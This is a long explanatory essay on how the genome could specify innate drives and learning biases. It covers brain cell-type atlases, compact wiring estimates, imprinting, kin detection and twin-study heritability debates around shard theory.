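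A bigger learning subsystem therefore needs more cells of the same types but hardly any new types. Chen and Macosko think this helps explain how the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons divided for longer or in greater numbers.

Copying a circuit doesn't help with innate rules, because swallowing and shivering have different inputs, outputs and timing. Chen and Macosko estimate that the steering subsystem handles hundreds of fixed behavior patterns, and they argue that each needs its own specialized circuit. Such a circuit needs only enough cells to survive minor damage and send a clear signal. That would explain why most cell types in these regions are very rare, with perhaps a few thousand neurons each.

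They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated particular groups of cells in rodents. Different groups produced thirst, itch, nausea, the feeling of needing air, and the effects of being isolated. This is more direct evidence than the scaling pattern, because it shows what some of the cells do.

The scaling exponent a depends largely on how many cell types neighboring patches share. If two neighboring patches of brainstem have no types in common, combining them doubles both the number of neurons and the number of types, so a is 1. If two patches of cortex have identical types, combining them doubles the number of neurons but adds no types, so a is 0. The exponent is good evidence that the brainstem is a patchwork and the cortex is not, but it doesn't show what the patches are for.

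### Why would a reward need its own cell type?

In his interview with Marblestone, Patel asked several times why each reward function would need a different cell type. The question is reasonable, because a computer can store a thousand different rules on identical memory chips. The computational neuroscientist Patrick Mineault used to regard cell types as just an "implementation detail", but changed his mind partly because of conversations with Marblestone, Byrnes and Zador. In his essay *Cell types: encoding the brain's BIOS* (2026), he tries to answer the question by examining what the genome can encode about the brain's connections.

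Genes specify proteins, some of which end up on cell surfaces, but they can't specify one particular neuron. A growing nerve fiber follows chemical cues through the brain and tends to form synapses with cells whose surface proteins match its own. If two neurons have the same proteins and are in the same place, a fiber that can connect to one can connect equally well to the other. For a signal to reach only one of them, the genes must make the two cells chemically different. If the difference lasts, sequencing is likely to show them as two cell types.

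The mouse's need for company is an example. If its reunion cells and isolation cells were chemically identical, the genes couldn't have wired one group to inhibit the other.

Memory chips can be identical because someone writes the information to them later. The same is true of cells in the cortex, whose connections change with experience. An innate reward has to work before the animal has learned anything, so it must be in the wiring from the start.

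One finding from Langlieb and colleagues fits this explanation. In the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, the neurons that send fibers to other regions are the most specialized and have close relatives only nearby, while local neurons tend to have relatives in many parts of the brain. A cell whose fiber must find a distant target may need a more distinctive identity, though they didn't test that idea.

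Besides differing in their wiring, cell types can differ in which neuropeptides they release and respond to. Langlieb and colleagues looked for the smallest set of genes that would identify each type, and they usually needed three. The odds of being useful for this were nearly six times as high for neuropeptide genes as for other genes. So the answer to Patel is that an innate reward needs cells with their own connections or chemical signals, and either generally requires a distinct pattern of gene activity.

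### A wiring table in 250 kilobytes

If genes specify connections between cell types rather than individual neurons, describing the innate wiring requires a table with one entry for each ordered pair of types. Each entry records whether the first type connects to the second. The table for the roundworm's 302 neurons has the same form, but its entries are for pairs of individual neurons.

- Entries: 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million
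- At 1 bit per entry: 25 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes
- If only 1% of the pairs connect: 25 million × 0.081 bits = about 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes

The last figure is smaller because a table in which nearly every entry is "no" compresses well. If a fraction p of the entries are "yes", the average entry needs −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits, which is 0.081 when p is 0.01. Nobody has measured p for the whole brain, so the 1% is an assumption. The table would take about 1.5 megabytes if p were 10%, and at most 3.1 megabytes for any p.

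The list of every synapse in a human brain came to 460 terabytes, nearly two billion times 250 kilobytes. Most of the reduction in size comes from treating all cells of a type alike.

A table that records only which cell types connect leaves out how strong the connections are. Recording the strength of each of the 250,000 connections on a 16-step scale would add 125 kilobytes. If there are 50 neuropeptides, recording which ones each type releases and responds to would add about 60 kilobytes more. The table also omits where each type is, how many cells it has and how an embryo makes them, and nobody knows how much DNA it takes to specify these things. But the connections would fit easily into the part of the genome that natural selection preserves.

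Byrnes's 5,000 lines of pseudocode also come to 250 kilobytes, by coincidence. The match doesn't confirm either estimate, because both depend on round numbers that someone chose. The table covers the whole brain, whereas his lines cover only the hypothalamus.

General wiring rules could be shorter than a table of every connection between cell types. Suppose each type is labeled by which of 12 genes are on and which are off. That allows 2¹² = 4,096 labels, not far from the number of types in the mouse atlases. One rule might be that cells with gene A on and gene B off connect to cells with gene C on. A quarter of the labels qualify as senders and half as receivers, so this rule connects about 2.1 million pairs of labels. A rule that specifies all 12 genes for both sender and receiver connects only one pair.

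For each gene on each side, a rule can require it to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That gives 3²⁴ possible rules, so specifying one takes about 38 bits, and a thousand would fit in 5 kilobytes. Several rules together can produce more elaborate networks, such as a stack of layers, each feeding the next.

Labeling cell types takes little space in the genome in a scheme like this, since thirty genes that are each on or off could label a billion types. Giving each type its own properties and connections takes much more. So a large number of types doesn't need a large genome, and some of the differences between types may have no function.

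### What else could explain the variety?

Counts of cell types depend on how finely researchers divide the cells. Yao's atlas sorts the cells of the same mouse brain into 34, 338, 1,201 or 5,322 groups, depending on the level of classification. Langlieb and colleagues kept splitting clusters until they could no longer find at least three genes that clearly separated the halves, and a stricter rule would have produced fewer clusters. Hongkui Zeng, a senior member of Yao's team, points out in a review that cells differ in many ways at once, which makes types hard to define.

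The smallest clusters are also somewhat hard to tell apart. Yao and colleagues tested how well a program could assign cells back to their original groups, and its median accuracy was 98% for subclasses but 87% for the smallest clusters. Some clusters may be temporary states of one cell type, since a neuron's gene activity changes with what it has been doing.

Grouping cell types more coarsely might weaken the contrast between regions. Yao and colleagues found that the upper part of the brain has fewer types of neuron, but that these differ greatly from one another. The lower part, which includes the hypothalamus, has more types, but they are more alike. Merging similar types would therefore remove more of them from the lower part. The similarity Yao and colleagues found doesn't fit very well with Chen and Macosko's description of the brainstem and hypothalamus as full of "highly discrete"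 types. They may both be right, since closely related types can still have a few clear differences, but the size of the contrast between regions depends on how finely the types are divided.

Sampling is a smaller problem in mice, where Langlieb and colleagues estimate that they found about 90% of the types. However, they could locate only 1,937 of their 4,998 clusters in brain slices, so their ranking of regions leaves out more than half of the clusters. The neuron counts for each region are also estimates. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) had to scale up their counts from brain slices in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*. Better data would probably reveal more rare types in the brainstem, which would strengthen the contrast.

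A more serious difficulty is that many cell types in these regions have nothing to do with reward. The hypothalamus also releases hormones, and the brainstem controls breathing, heart rate, eye movements and swallowing. A swallowing circuit, for example, can keep food out of the airway without making the animal want anything.

The retina shows that a region can have many cell types without having any drives or preferences. According to The Transmitter, it was the first complex tissue for which researchers made an atlas of this kind. Joshua Sanes, a neuroscientist who worked on the atlas, counts 130 cell types in the mouse retina, about 45 of which are types of retinal ganglion cell. Many retinal types perform a particular calculation, such as detecting upward motion, which supports Chen and Macosko's claim that fixed calculations need specialized cells.

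Some of the variety may reflect where cells came from in the embryo. In fruit flies, a neuron's gene activity depends mostly on which cell it descended from and when it was born. Siletti and colleagues also found that the human clusters largely follow developmental origin. The hindbrain develops as a row of segments, and its adult neurons still express different Hox genes, which mark position along the body. Two neurons that do the same job in neighboring segments could therefore count as different types.

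This objection only partly succeeds, because a mark of origin can also guide wiring. A fiber that recognizes cells from one segment can connect to them and not to others. The objection does still mean that a separate cell type isn't proof of a separate function.

One cell type can also do several jobs. In *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology*, Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) studied the zebrafish version of the superior colliculus, the structure that detects looming shapes in mice. Neurons with very similar gene activity differed in shape and in their responses to what the fish saw, depending on where in the structure the neurons were. So genes can give neurons different roles based on position as well as cell type, and counting types could underestimate the number of innate rules.

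In other cases, many cell types share one job. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell groups in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, the hormone that some weight-loss drugs imitate, and together influence many behaviors. But Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 types of dopamine neuron in the whole mouse brain, fewer than the roughly 20 in a fruit fly. If dopamine carries the reward signal for most drives, many drives must share a few types of dopamine neuron.

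### From types to drives

If 3,000 of the mouse's cell types are in the steering subsystem, estimating the number of drives requires guessing what share of those types relate to reward and how many types each drive uses. The table is based on the assumption that no two drives share a type.

| Types per drive | If 10% of types serve drives | If 50% of types serve drives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 drives | 750 drives |
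| 10 | 30 drives | 150 drives |
| 100 | 3 drives | 15 drives |

None of these guesses is absurd, since the need for company seems to rely on two main groups of cells and hunger involves many more. The cell counts are compatible with three drives or 750, and there could be more if drives share cell types.

Writers describe the number of innate drives very differently. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Zador writes that "a small set of wants" keeps control of a much larger cognitive system. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes an "intricate scaffold" of rewards, including some for play, exploration and imitation, and others that nobody has named yet. Chen and Macosko describe a long list of aversions, from bitter tastes to embarrassment, and an equally varied set of pleasures.

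They may disagree less than it seems. A hundred drives would be a long list, but still a small set compared with everything a person knows. The number also depends on what counts as a drive, since hunger could be one item or thirteen. But the atlases don't support concluding from the genomic bottleneck that evolution gave us only five or six basic wants.

Experiments that stimulate one group of cells at a time provide better evidence against such a short list. Thirst, itch, nausea, hunger, pain, warmth, sex, sleep, the need for air and the need for company make ten, without counting curiosity or the wish for approval. The atlases should make this list easier to extend, because researchers can use Langlieb's sets of marker genes to target most cell types separately and see whether a mouse seeks or avoids the effect.

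The case for a compact specification is stronger. If genes mostly connect neurons by type, a complete table of connections between 5,000 types would take up at most about 3 megabytes, however many drives those types served.

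## What can genes shape besides reward?

The connections between cell types determine which drives an animal has. They also determine which signals reach each part of the brain and what that part can learn from them. Both affect what the animal comes to value, so a complete list of its innate drives would leave out some of what its genes specify.

### Content, architecture and timing

*Rethinking Innateness* (1996), a book by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues, distinguishes three ways genes can constrain what an animal comes to know and do. They can fix the content of its knowledge, the architecture of its brain, or the timing of its development. Elman's *Origins of language* (1999) gives examples of each from brains and artificial neural networks.

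| What genes fix | Examples in brains | Examples in artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The synapses that store a piece of knowledge | Connection strengths that a programmer sets before training |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers of cortex, connections between regions | Number of layers, learning rule, separate input channels |
| Timing | When cells divide, when synapses grow and die back, when each sense matures | The order in which the network gets its examples |

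Encoding content takes the most detailed instructions, because genes would have to specify individual synapses. Genes can act less directly by changing the timing of development. If bone starts to form late in an embryo, for example, other tissues may already have used some of the cells that would have become bone. The limb then ends up shorter without any gene specifying a short limb.

Timing can affect learning too. In one of Elman's simulations, a network learning to predict the next word failed on a language with sentences like "the cat who the dogs chase runs toward me". It succeeded when its memory started very short and gradually lengthened, even though the sentences and the error signal were the same. The benefit may not be general, since Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks learned best with the full language and a full memory from the start.

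Elman and colleagues think that genes rarely, if ever, fix content in the cortex. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes to cortex that normally handles sound, it developed many of the properties of visual cortex. Fetal cortex transplanted to a new place also developed to suit the signals it received there. Elman and colleagues also cite the genome's small capacity, but the rewiring experiments are better evidence. They don't count against innate drives, though, because genes could still fix those in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

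Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby (2013) expect far more innate content, with separate concepts and rules for each kind of problem. *Rethinking Innateness* cautions that a general learning process can produce a specialized ability without a specialized mechanism if the architecture, timing and surroundings are right.

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) propose another way genes could guide learning. They suggest that the brain has many cost functions (scores for how badly a network is doing), which differ between areas and change with age. Most artificial networks learn by reducing just one. A brain area might first learn to find faces from a crude cue, such as two dots above a line. Later, signals from areas that handle social rewards might train it to tell expressions apart. Marblestone and colleagues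 argue that genes can often specify a way of scoring solutions with less information than the solution itself would take. They call much of this a sketch, but several well-studied animals do learn on a schedule.

### Three days to find a mother

Newly hatched chicks follow a conspicuous moving object and come to prefer it, just as goslings can become attached to a boot. According to McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026), fifteen minutes with a rotating red box is enough to produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

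Chicks that have never seen a hen will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, attracted mainly by its head and neck. The cue is crude enough that they will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, although polecats prey on them. The preference needs a little experience to appear. Chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator don't show it, but it appears if someone picks them up and puts them in a running wheel.

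A different part of the brain learns what the particular mother looks like. Chicks can't imprint if researchers remove a small region of the forebrain. In the two-process theory McCabe describes, the inborn preference brings the chick close to something animate, and the learning system then records that thing's features.

Imprinting is possible for only about three days after hatching. The thyroid hormone T3 helps start this period. T3 levels in the brain peak around hatching and rise further during training. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* reports that blocking the hormone's production at that stage impairs imprinting.

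Injections show that the hormone T3 has a causal role. Chicks that had spent their first days in the dark could no longer imprint on day 4, but they could if they received T3 half an hour before training. The injection also worked on day 6, but not on day 8 or 10, so something else must eventually end the sensitive period. Caffeine, serotonin and dopamine didn't reopen it on day 4. A dose of T3 on the first day, without training, left chicks able to imprint a week later.

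For imprinting to work, the genome has to specify a rough detector for heads, a region that learns, and the timing of a hormone. It doesn't have to specify the mother's appearance, because a chick can learn that from the first animal it meets, which is nearly always its mother. The genome also relies on experience before hatching. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* notes that ducklings learn to prefer their own species' maternal call only if they have heard contact calls while in the egg.

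Chicks seem to find it rewarding to be near a familiar object, but that reward alone doesn't explain why a red box matters a lot to a chick that first encountered it on day 2 and little to one that first encountered it on day 8.

### When pain makes a smell attractive

Timing can even reverse what an animal learns from the same event. If a rat pup eight days old or younger gets a mild electric shock along with a new smell, it later approaches that smell. After the ninth day, around when pups start walking, the same training makes them avoid it.

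*Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* gives a possible reason. Pain in the nest may come from the mother stepping on her pups, and a pup that learned to avoid her smell would lose its source of milk and warmth.

In 2006, Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan showed that the mother's presence can temporarily switch older pups back to the earlier response. From day 10 to day 15, pups trained alone learn to avoid the smell, while pups trained with their mother learn to like it. *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* explains that the mother's smell acts through the hypothalamus to lower corticosterone, a stress hormone that the amygdala needs at this age to take part in fear learning.

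*Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* reports that putting corticosterone back into the amygdala made pups learn to avoid the smell even with their mother there, which is strong evidence that the hormone controls the switch to avoidance. The human evidence is more limited, but *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* describes an experiment in which children came to prefer a cue that preceded something unpleasant if their mother was with them, and to dislike it if they were alone.

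The genome has to specify when the amygdala takes part and how the mother's smell can prevent this, but not the smell itself, which the pup learns. A list of rewards that only counted shocks as bad would make the wrong prediction for young pups. Pups of that age squirm and cry out when shocked, so we can't plausibly explain the error by supposing that they enjoy the shock.

Puberty is easier to describe in terms of reward. Adult male hamsters return to a place where they have encountered a female's scent, but juvenile males don't unless they are given testosterone. The hormone seems to make the scent rewarding, so a list of drives could include this attraction if it also recorded when each drive begins. Similarly, a boy who covers his eyes when people kiss in films may find kissing appealing at 14 without anyone having taught him to.

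Hormones can also change how an animal uses something it learned earlier. Indigo buntings, the birds Stephen Emlen raised in a planetarium, learn the pattern of the night sky long before they leave the nest. Marblestone and colleagues point out that hormones later determine whether a bunting uses this knowledge to fly north in spring or south in fall.

### Who counts as a brother or sister?

Early experience affects whom some animals want to mate with, as well as whom they follow. Japanese quail, for instance, prefer first cousins to the birds they grew up with. People also tend to avoid sex with their siblings and are unusually willing to help them. Nobody can see genetic relatedness directly, so for genes to produce either tendency, the brain needs some other way to tell who is a sibling.

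Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain keeps a running estimate for each familiar person, which they call a kinship index. In simplified form, their rules are:

1. If my mother cared for this person as a newborn, set the index high.
2. Otherwise, raise the index gradually with each year that we live together while growing up.
3. The higher the index, the more willing I am to help this person.
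4. The higher the index, the more disgusting I find the idea of sex with this person.

Only older siblings can use the first rule, since a younger child wasn't alive when its older brothers and sisters were born. The theory therefore predicts that years of living together matter when the newborn cue is missing, and matter little or not at all when it is present.

The researchers surveyed more than 600 people, mostly around 20 years old. They asked 154 of them how many favors they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at sexual acts with a sibling, or ranked 19 offenses by how wrong they were. The table shows the correlation between each answer and years of living together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

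| What the researchers measured | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Favors and willingness to give a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, by rank | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, men's ratings | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Moral opposition to incest between other siblings | 0.38 | −0.01 |

People with the newborn cue also scored higher on helping, averaging 8.5 compared with 7.0 for those without it. People without the cue reached the same level only after roughly 14 to 18 years of living together. Although helping and disgust are very different reactions, the pattern is nearly the same for both, as one would expect if a single index controlled them.

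Lieberman and colleagues argue that children couldn't discover these cues through ordinary learning. To find out which cues go with relatedness, a child would already have to know who was related. Adults could tell children who their siblings are, but the survey suggests that this isn't the main influence. Years of living together predicted most of the answers better than people's beliefs about relatedness did, and still predicted them when people believed the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

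The evidence has some weak points. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in helping. The researchers assumed, without observing it, that a child had watched the mother with the baby if the two siblings had lived together since the younger one's birth and the older one was certain they had the same mother. Among older siblings, only 26 of the 128 pairs in the helping study lacked this cue.

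Later findings are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did, as one would expect if people rely on cues. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that aversion to incest was related to years spent living with a sibling of the same sex, not the opposite sex. Lieberman and colleagues had found the reverse for moral judgments. The later study's sample was small, so it is unclear how much weight its result deserves.

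Researchers also disagree about when the aversion forms. Joseph Shepher studied Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in groups of the same age and rarely married one another, and concluded that the aversion forms before the age of six. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, he relied on 14 marriages within such groups. In eight of them, the couple had been together only after the age of six, but in 12 they had been together only after the age of three, so the same data could support an earlier cutoff. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years two children lived together predicted answers better than the age at which they started. If so, the genome would need to specify a way to track those years rather than an early critical period.

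The brain has no direct way to tell who is a sibling. Innate drives such as "helping siblings feels good" and "sex with siblings is disgusting" would therefore depend largely on rules that identify siblings by cues. Family life then determines which people the drives apply to. When unrelated children grow up together, as on a kibbutz, the rules can produce a sexual aversion that serves no genetic purpose.

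### Easy lessons and hard ones

Genes can also make some connections easier to learn than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that produced a flash and a click with every lick. Some of the rats later became ill, and others got electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

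When a predictor is trained, each change is the learning rate times the error. A reward function sets how bad illness and shock are, which affects the error. Genes can separately give each pairing of cue and outcome its own learning rate.

In a hypothetical example, the learning rate is 0.5 for taste and illness and 0.01 for light and illness, an association at full strength has a value of 1, and the rat learns about each cue separately.

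- Taste, after one illness: 0.5
- Taste, after five illnesses: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97
- Light, after one illness: 0.01
- Light, after five illnesses: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.05

These rates are made up, but they show how equally bad outcomes can leave a rat with a strong dislike of one thing and almost no dislike of another. In 1982, Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which connected illness with taste and shock with the texture of the floor. Their finding makes it less likely that the older rats had learned from earlier meals that tastes are a better guide to illness than lights are.

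Monkeys have a similar bias about snakes. In an experiment published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videos to rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and weren't afraid of snakes. They had edited the videos so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw it panic at the snake and stay calm with the flowers became afraid of snakes, but monkeys that saw the opposite didn't become afraid of either.

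The bias seems to be specific to fear. When Cook and Mineka used the same images in puzzles with food rewards, monkeys learned just as fast with flowers as with snakes, which suggests that the snakes weren't simply easier to notice on the screen. The genome has to specify something about what snakes look like and a readiness to connect it with another monkey's alarm. Monkeys then learn from each other whether there is anything to fear.

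The monkey experiments don't rule out an explanation based only on rewards. All monkeys might have an innate dislike of snakes that is too weak to notice until another monkey's panic strengthens it. The rat results are harder to explain this way, because each group learned to avoid the cue that the other group ignored.

### Growing up without faces

Human babies are drawn from birth to patterns that resemble an upright face. The chick research led to a two-process theory for people too. One process, which Byrnes would place in the brainstem, turns a newborn's attention toward anything facelike. The other learns individual faces from what the newborn then sees.

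To see how much depends on experience, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. As *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes, the caretakers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys, although the young macaques could still hear and smell them. Brain scans then showed no face areas, but areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

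Studies disagree about whether monkeys deprived of faces are still interested in them. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had not seen a face for several months still preferred faces to other things. They initially liked human and monkey faces equally, but after seeing only one kind, they preferred that kind. In the 2017 report on Arcaro's experiment, the deprived monkeys didn't look at faces more than at other things, and the researchers concluded that the preference isn't innate. The experiments differed in species, length of deprivation and method of testing, so the question is still open, and Zador's argument that such preferences show innate face processing is less secure than it first appears.

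Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an artificial network to recognize images using only pictures without faces. It could still sort and distinguish faces without a significant loss in performance, and some of its units still responded selectively to them, though less specifically than usual. General visual learning may therefore provide much of the ability to recognize faces. This doesn't directly contradict the monkey results, because brain scans detect patches of many similar cells and could miss scattered ones.

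On either view, genes don't need to specify what any particular face looks like, since almost every infant sees thousands of faces. They do have to supply a general layout for visual cortex, and possibly a crude cue that makes an infant look at faces often. If looking at faces is innately rewarding, that drive would take little information to specify, but it wouldn't explain why a year without faces has effects that later experience can't fully undo.

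### A standard for singing

In some cases, genes supply a reward, but the environment determines what produces it. A young male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult, usually his father, and then practices until his own song resembles it. In 1965, Masakazu Konishi reported that white-crowned sparrows sang abnormally if he deafened them after they had heard an adult's song but before they had practiced. The birds apparently had to hear themselves and compare their own song with the one they remembered.

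This comparison seems to use the brain's reward system. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while playing noise over one syllable on some attempts. The neurons became less active when noise spoiled the syllable and more active when the syllable came out clean at a time when noise was likely. They responded as they would to an unexpectedly small or large reward, although no food was involved.

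The genome has to supply a period for memorizing a song, a way to compare the bird's voice with the memory, and a link from that comparison to the dopamine neurons, but the song itself comes from the father. The rule "singing that matches the memory is rewarding" is short and probably correct, but it doesn't specify what the bird will try to sing. The baker's idea of a good crumb could have begun similarly, with a loaf that somebody else made.

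What a young zebra finch sings depends on more than its father's song. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues reported that young finches copied the odd songs of males that had grown up without a tutor, but changed them slightly. Their own pupils changed the songs again, and after three or four generations the songs were close to those of wild birds. The young birds therefore had inborn biases about what to copy, which together could turn an odd song into something like the normal one over generations.

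### Could a longer reward function cover all this?

A more complicated reward function can cover some of these cases. Its inputs can include the animal's age, its hormones and the individuals it grew up with. One line of code might make female scent rewarding only after puberty. Another might make helping someone more rewarding if the kinship index for that person is high.

This doesn't work as well for Garcia's rats. For them to associate illness with tastes but not lights, the reward function would need to store what they had recently tasted and penalize them for tasting it again. It would then contain a learning system with the same bias built in. The chicks and the deprived monkeys pose a similar problem, because age changes how well part of the brain can learn. Calling all of this "reward" would keep the account complete, but the word would then cover almost everything genes specify.

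Adding learning biases doesn't necessarily make the specification much longer. Suppose genes set a separate learning rate, on a 16-step scale, for every combination of 100 kinds of cue, 20 kinds of outcome and 10 stages of life.

- Learning rates: 100 × 20 × 10 = 20,000
- At 4 bits each: 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes

That is 4% of the 250 kilobytes that Byrnes's pseudocode would take up. This figure leaves out the detectors for each kind of cue, which would probably need more space than the rates. The number of separate settings grows much faster than the storage they need. Even if 99% of the combinations had the same default rate, there would still be 200 exceptions, which is more than the number of drives on most proposed lists.

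## Does the heritability of values show that they are specified in detail?

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory, which traces adult values to a few crude innate rewards. Twin and adoption studies suggest that genetic differences explain much of why people differ in personality, politics and morals, so he concluded that genes must contribute far more than those rewards.

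### Miller's case

Miller calls shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account of the mind. In his view, accepting a few innate rewards doesn't change that, because even the strictest behaviorists of the 1920s agreed that sugar is rewarding by nature. His main evidence comes from behavior genetics, which studies how genetic differences between people relate to differences in what they do. Researchers have found some genetic influence on practically every psychological trait that varies between people and can be measured reliably. Growing up in the same home usually makes much less difference to what adults are like than genes do.

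The largest summary of this research, *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. These covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with many pairs counted more than once. On average, 49% of the variation in a trait was associated with genetic variation. This average covers blood pressure and psychiatric disorders as well as social values. For personality alone, *Heritability of personality* reports 47% from twin studies but only 22% from family and adoption studies.

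Miller also points out that genetic influence often grows with age. Genes account for about 20% of the variation in intelligence in infancy and about 80% in adulthood. He argues that their influence should shrink with age if genes merely set up some rewards before birth and experience did the rest. Genes also affect mate preferences, voting and parenting styles, which appear only later in life. Brain scans show that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, although shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out mostly random.

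Finally, Miller thinks that Turner's argument about learned concepts would also rule out traits that we know evolved. Genes can't use a finished spine or retina as a guide to building one, yet evolution produced both by keeping the variants that happened to build better ones. Miller sees no reason why values should be different.

### What heritability measures

The percentages above are heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic variation:

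- Heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes explains heritability by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye color would vary much less than it does now and height somewhat less, while native languages would vary just as much. The number of arms people have would also vary nearly as much, because most people with fewer than two have lost one in an accident. The heritability of arm number is therefore low, even though genes cause people to grow arms.

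Twins make it possible to estimate heritability without looking at any DNA. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the ones that vary. In the simplest model, A is the genetic share of the variation and C is the share due to growing up in the same family:

- Correlation between identical twins = A + C
- Correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C
- So A = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

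If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.3, then additive genetic effects (A) account for 0.4 of the variance and shared environment (C) for 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck and measurement error.

The method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins just because they are identical. Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical, and studies of those families suggest the assumption is reasonable. The behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whose book Byrnes discusses, accepts that the similarity of identical twins is real but advises against worrying about the second decimal place of heritability estimates.

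Byrnes cites research in which upbringing strongly affected people's political party and religion, but not how liberal or conservative they were. Many people seem to keep the party or religion they grew up with and find a position within it that suits them.

### An opinion that no gene describes

Suppose a town is debating a ban on live music after ten at night. Genes make half of the residents very sensitive to noise and the other half much less so. Over the years, the sensitive ones tend to choose quiet streets, listen to neighbors who complain, and come round to the ban. A resident's support, on a scale from 0 to 100, is:

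- 50, plus or minus 8 for sensitivity to noise, plus or minus 6 for everything else in the person's life

If the two influences are independent, a quarter of the residents score 64, a quarter 52, a quarter 48 and a quarter 36. The genetic variance is 8² = 64 and the remaining variance is 6² = 36, so support for the ban is 64% heritable. No gene encodes anything about music, closing times or local government. The two groups differ genetically only in how unpleasant they find noise.

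| What we assume about the town | Genetic variance | Other variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the residents are more sensitive to noise | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| The same, but residents' lives differ more (±16) | 64 | 256 | 20% |
| Everyone is equally sensitive to noise | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| Genes give everyone the same detailed opinion on music licensing | 0 | 36 | 0% |

In the last row, the genome would contain far more information about the ban than in the first, yet heritability is zero because nobody differs genetically. We therefore can't infer from heritability whether genes specify a value in detail, or at all. Heritability also doesn't measure the average level of support. If a newspaper campaign raised everyone's support by 20 points, heritability in the first row would still be 64%. American attitudes to gay marriage changed within a generation, too fast for genetic change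 to be the cause, but differences between individuals could have been heritable throughout.

Miller helped produce a real example of this. *The Heritability and Genetic Correlates of Mobile Phone Use* (2012) reports on 1,036 Australian teenage twins. Between 34% and 60% of the variation in how much they used their phones was genetic, depending on the measure, even though evolution can't have specified a wish to send text messages.

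Part of the explanation may be that sociable people like to call their friends, since the genetic influences on phone use overlapped with those on extraversion. But the genetic correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.4, so this overlap would account for at most 16% of the genetic variation in phone use. The rest must also come from genes that evolved for other reasons. So the genetic influence on an attitude needn't come from genes dedicated to that attitude, even when it is mostly separate from the genetic influences on measured personality traits.

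Genes can influence values by routes that don't involve the brain's reward function. One reader of Byrnes's essays suggested that a small, weak boy has good reason to fear large, aggressive people and may grow up more anxious as a result. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. In that society, genes for red hair would predict low IQ scores. This is why Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, object that heritability doesn't show what causes a trait or how much genes contribute to its development.

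### The replies, and Miller's answers

Pope was surprised that Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes have this influence, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner had made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could affect it by changing how fast certain brain regions learn, for example, without encoding any mathematics.

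Byrnes finds twin studies convincing and thinks their results are what one should expect if people learn from innate rewards. People's reward functions differ genetically, and over time each person drifts toward a way of living that suits theirs. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never encounters them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to find those ideas and adopt them. Genetic influence on her politics would then increase with age because she had learned more.

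This explanation works only if people keep learning. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that they mostly do, apart from exceptions like regional accents and some childhood phobias. He also explains why parents have so little lasting effect. They can praise a child a few times a day, and the child may not enjoy it, but a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might have thousands a day, each rewarded immediately.

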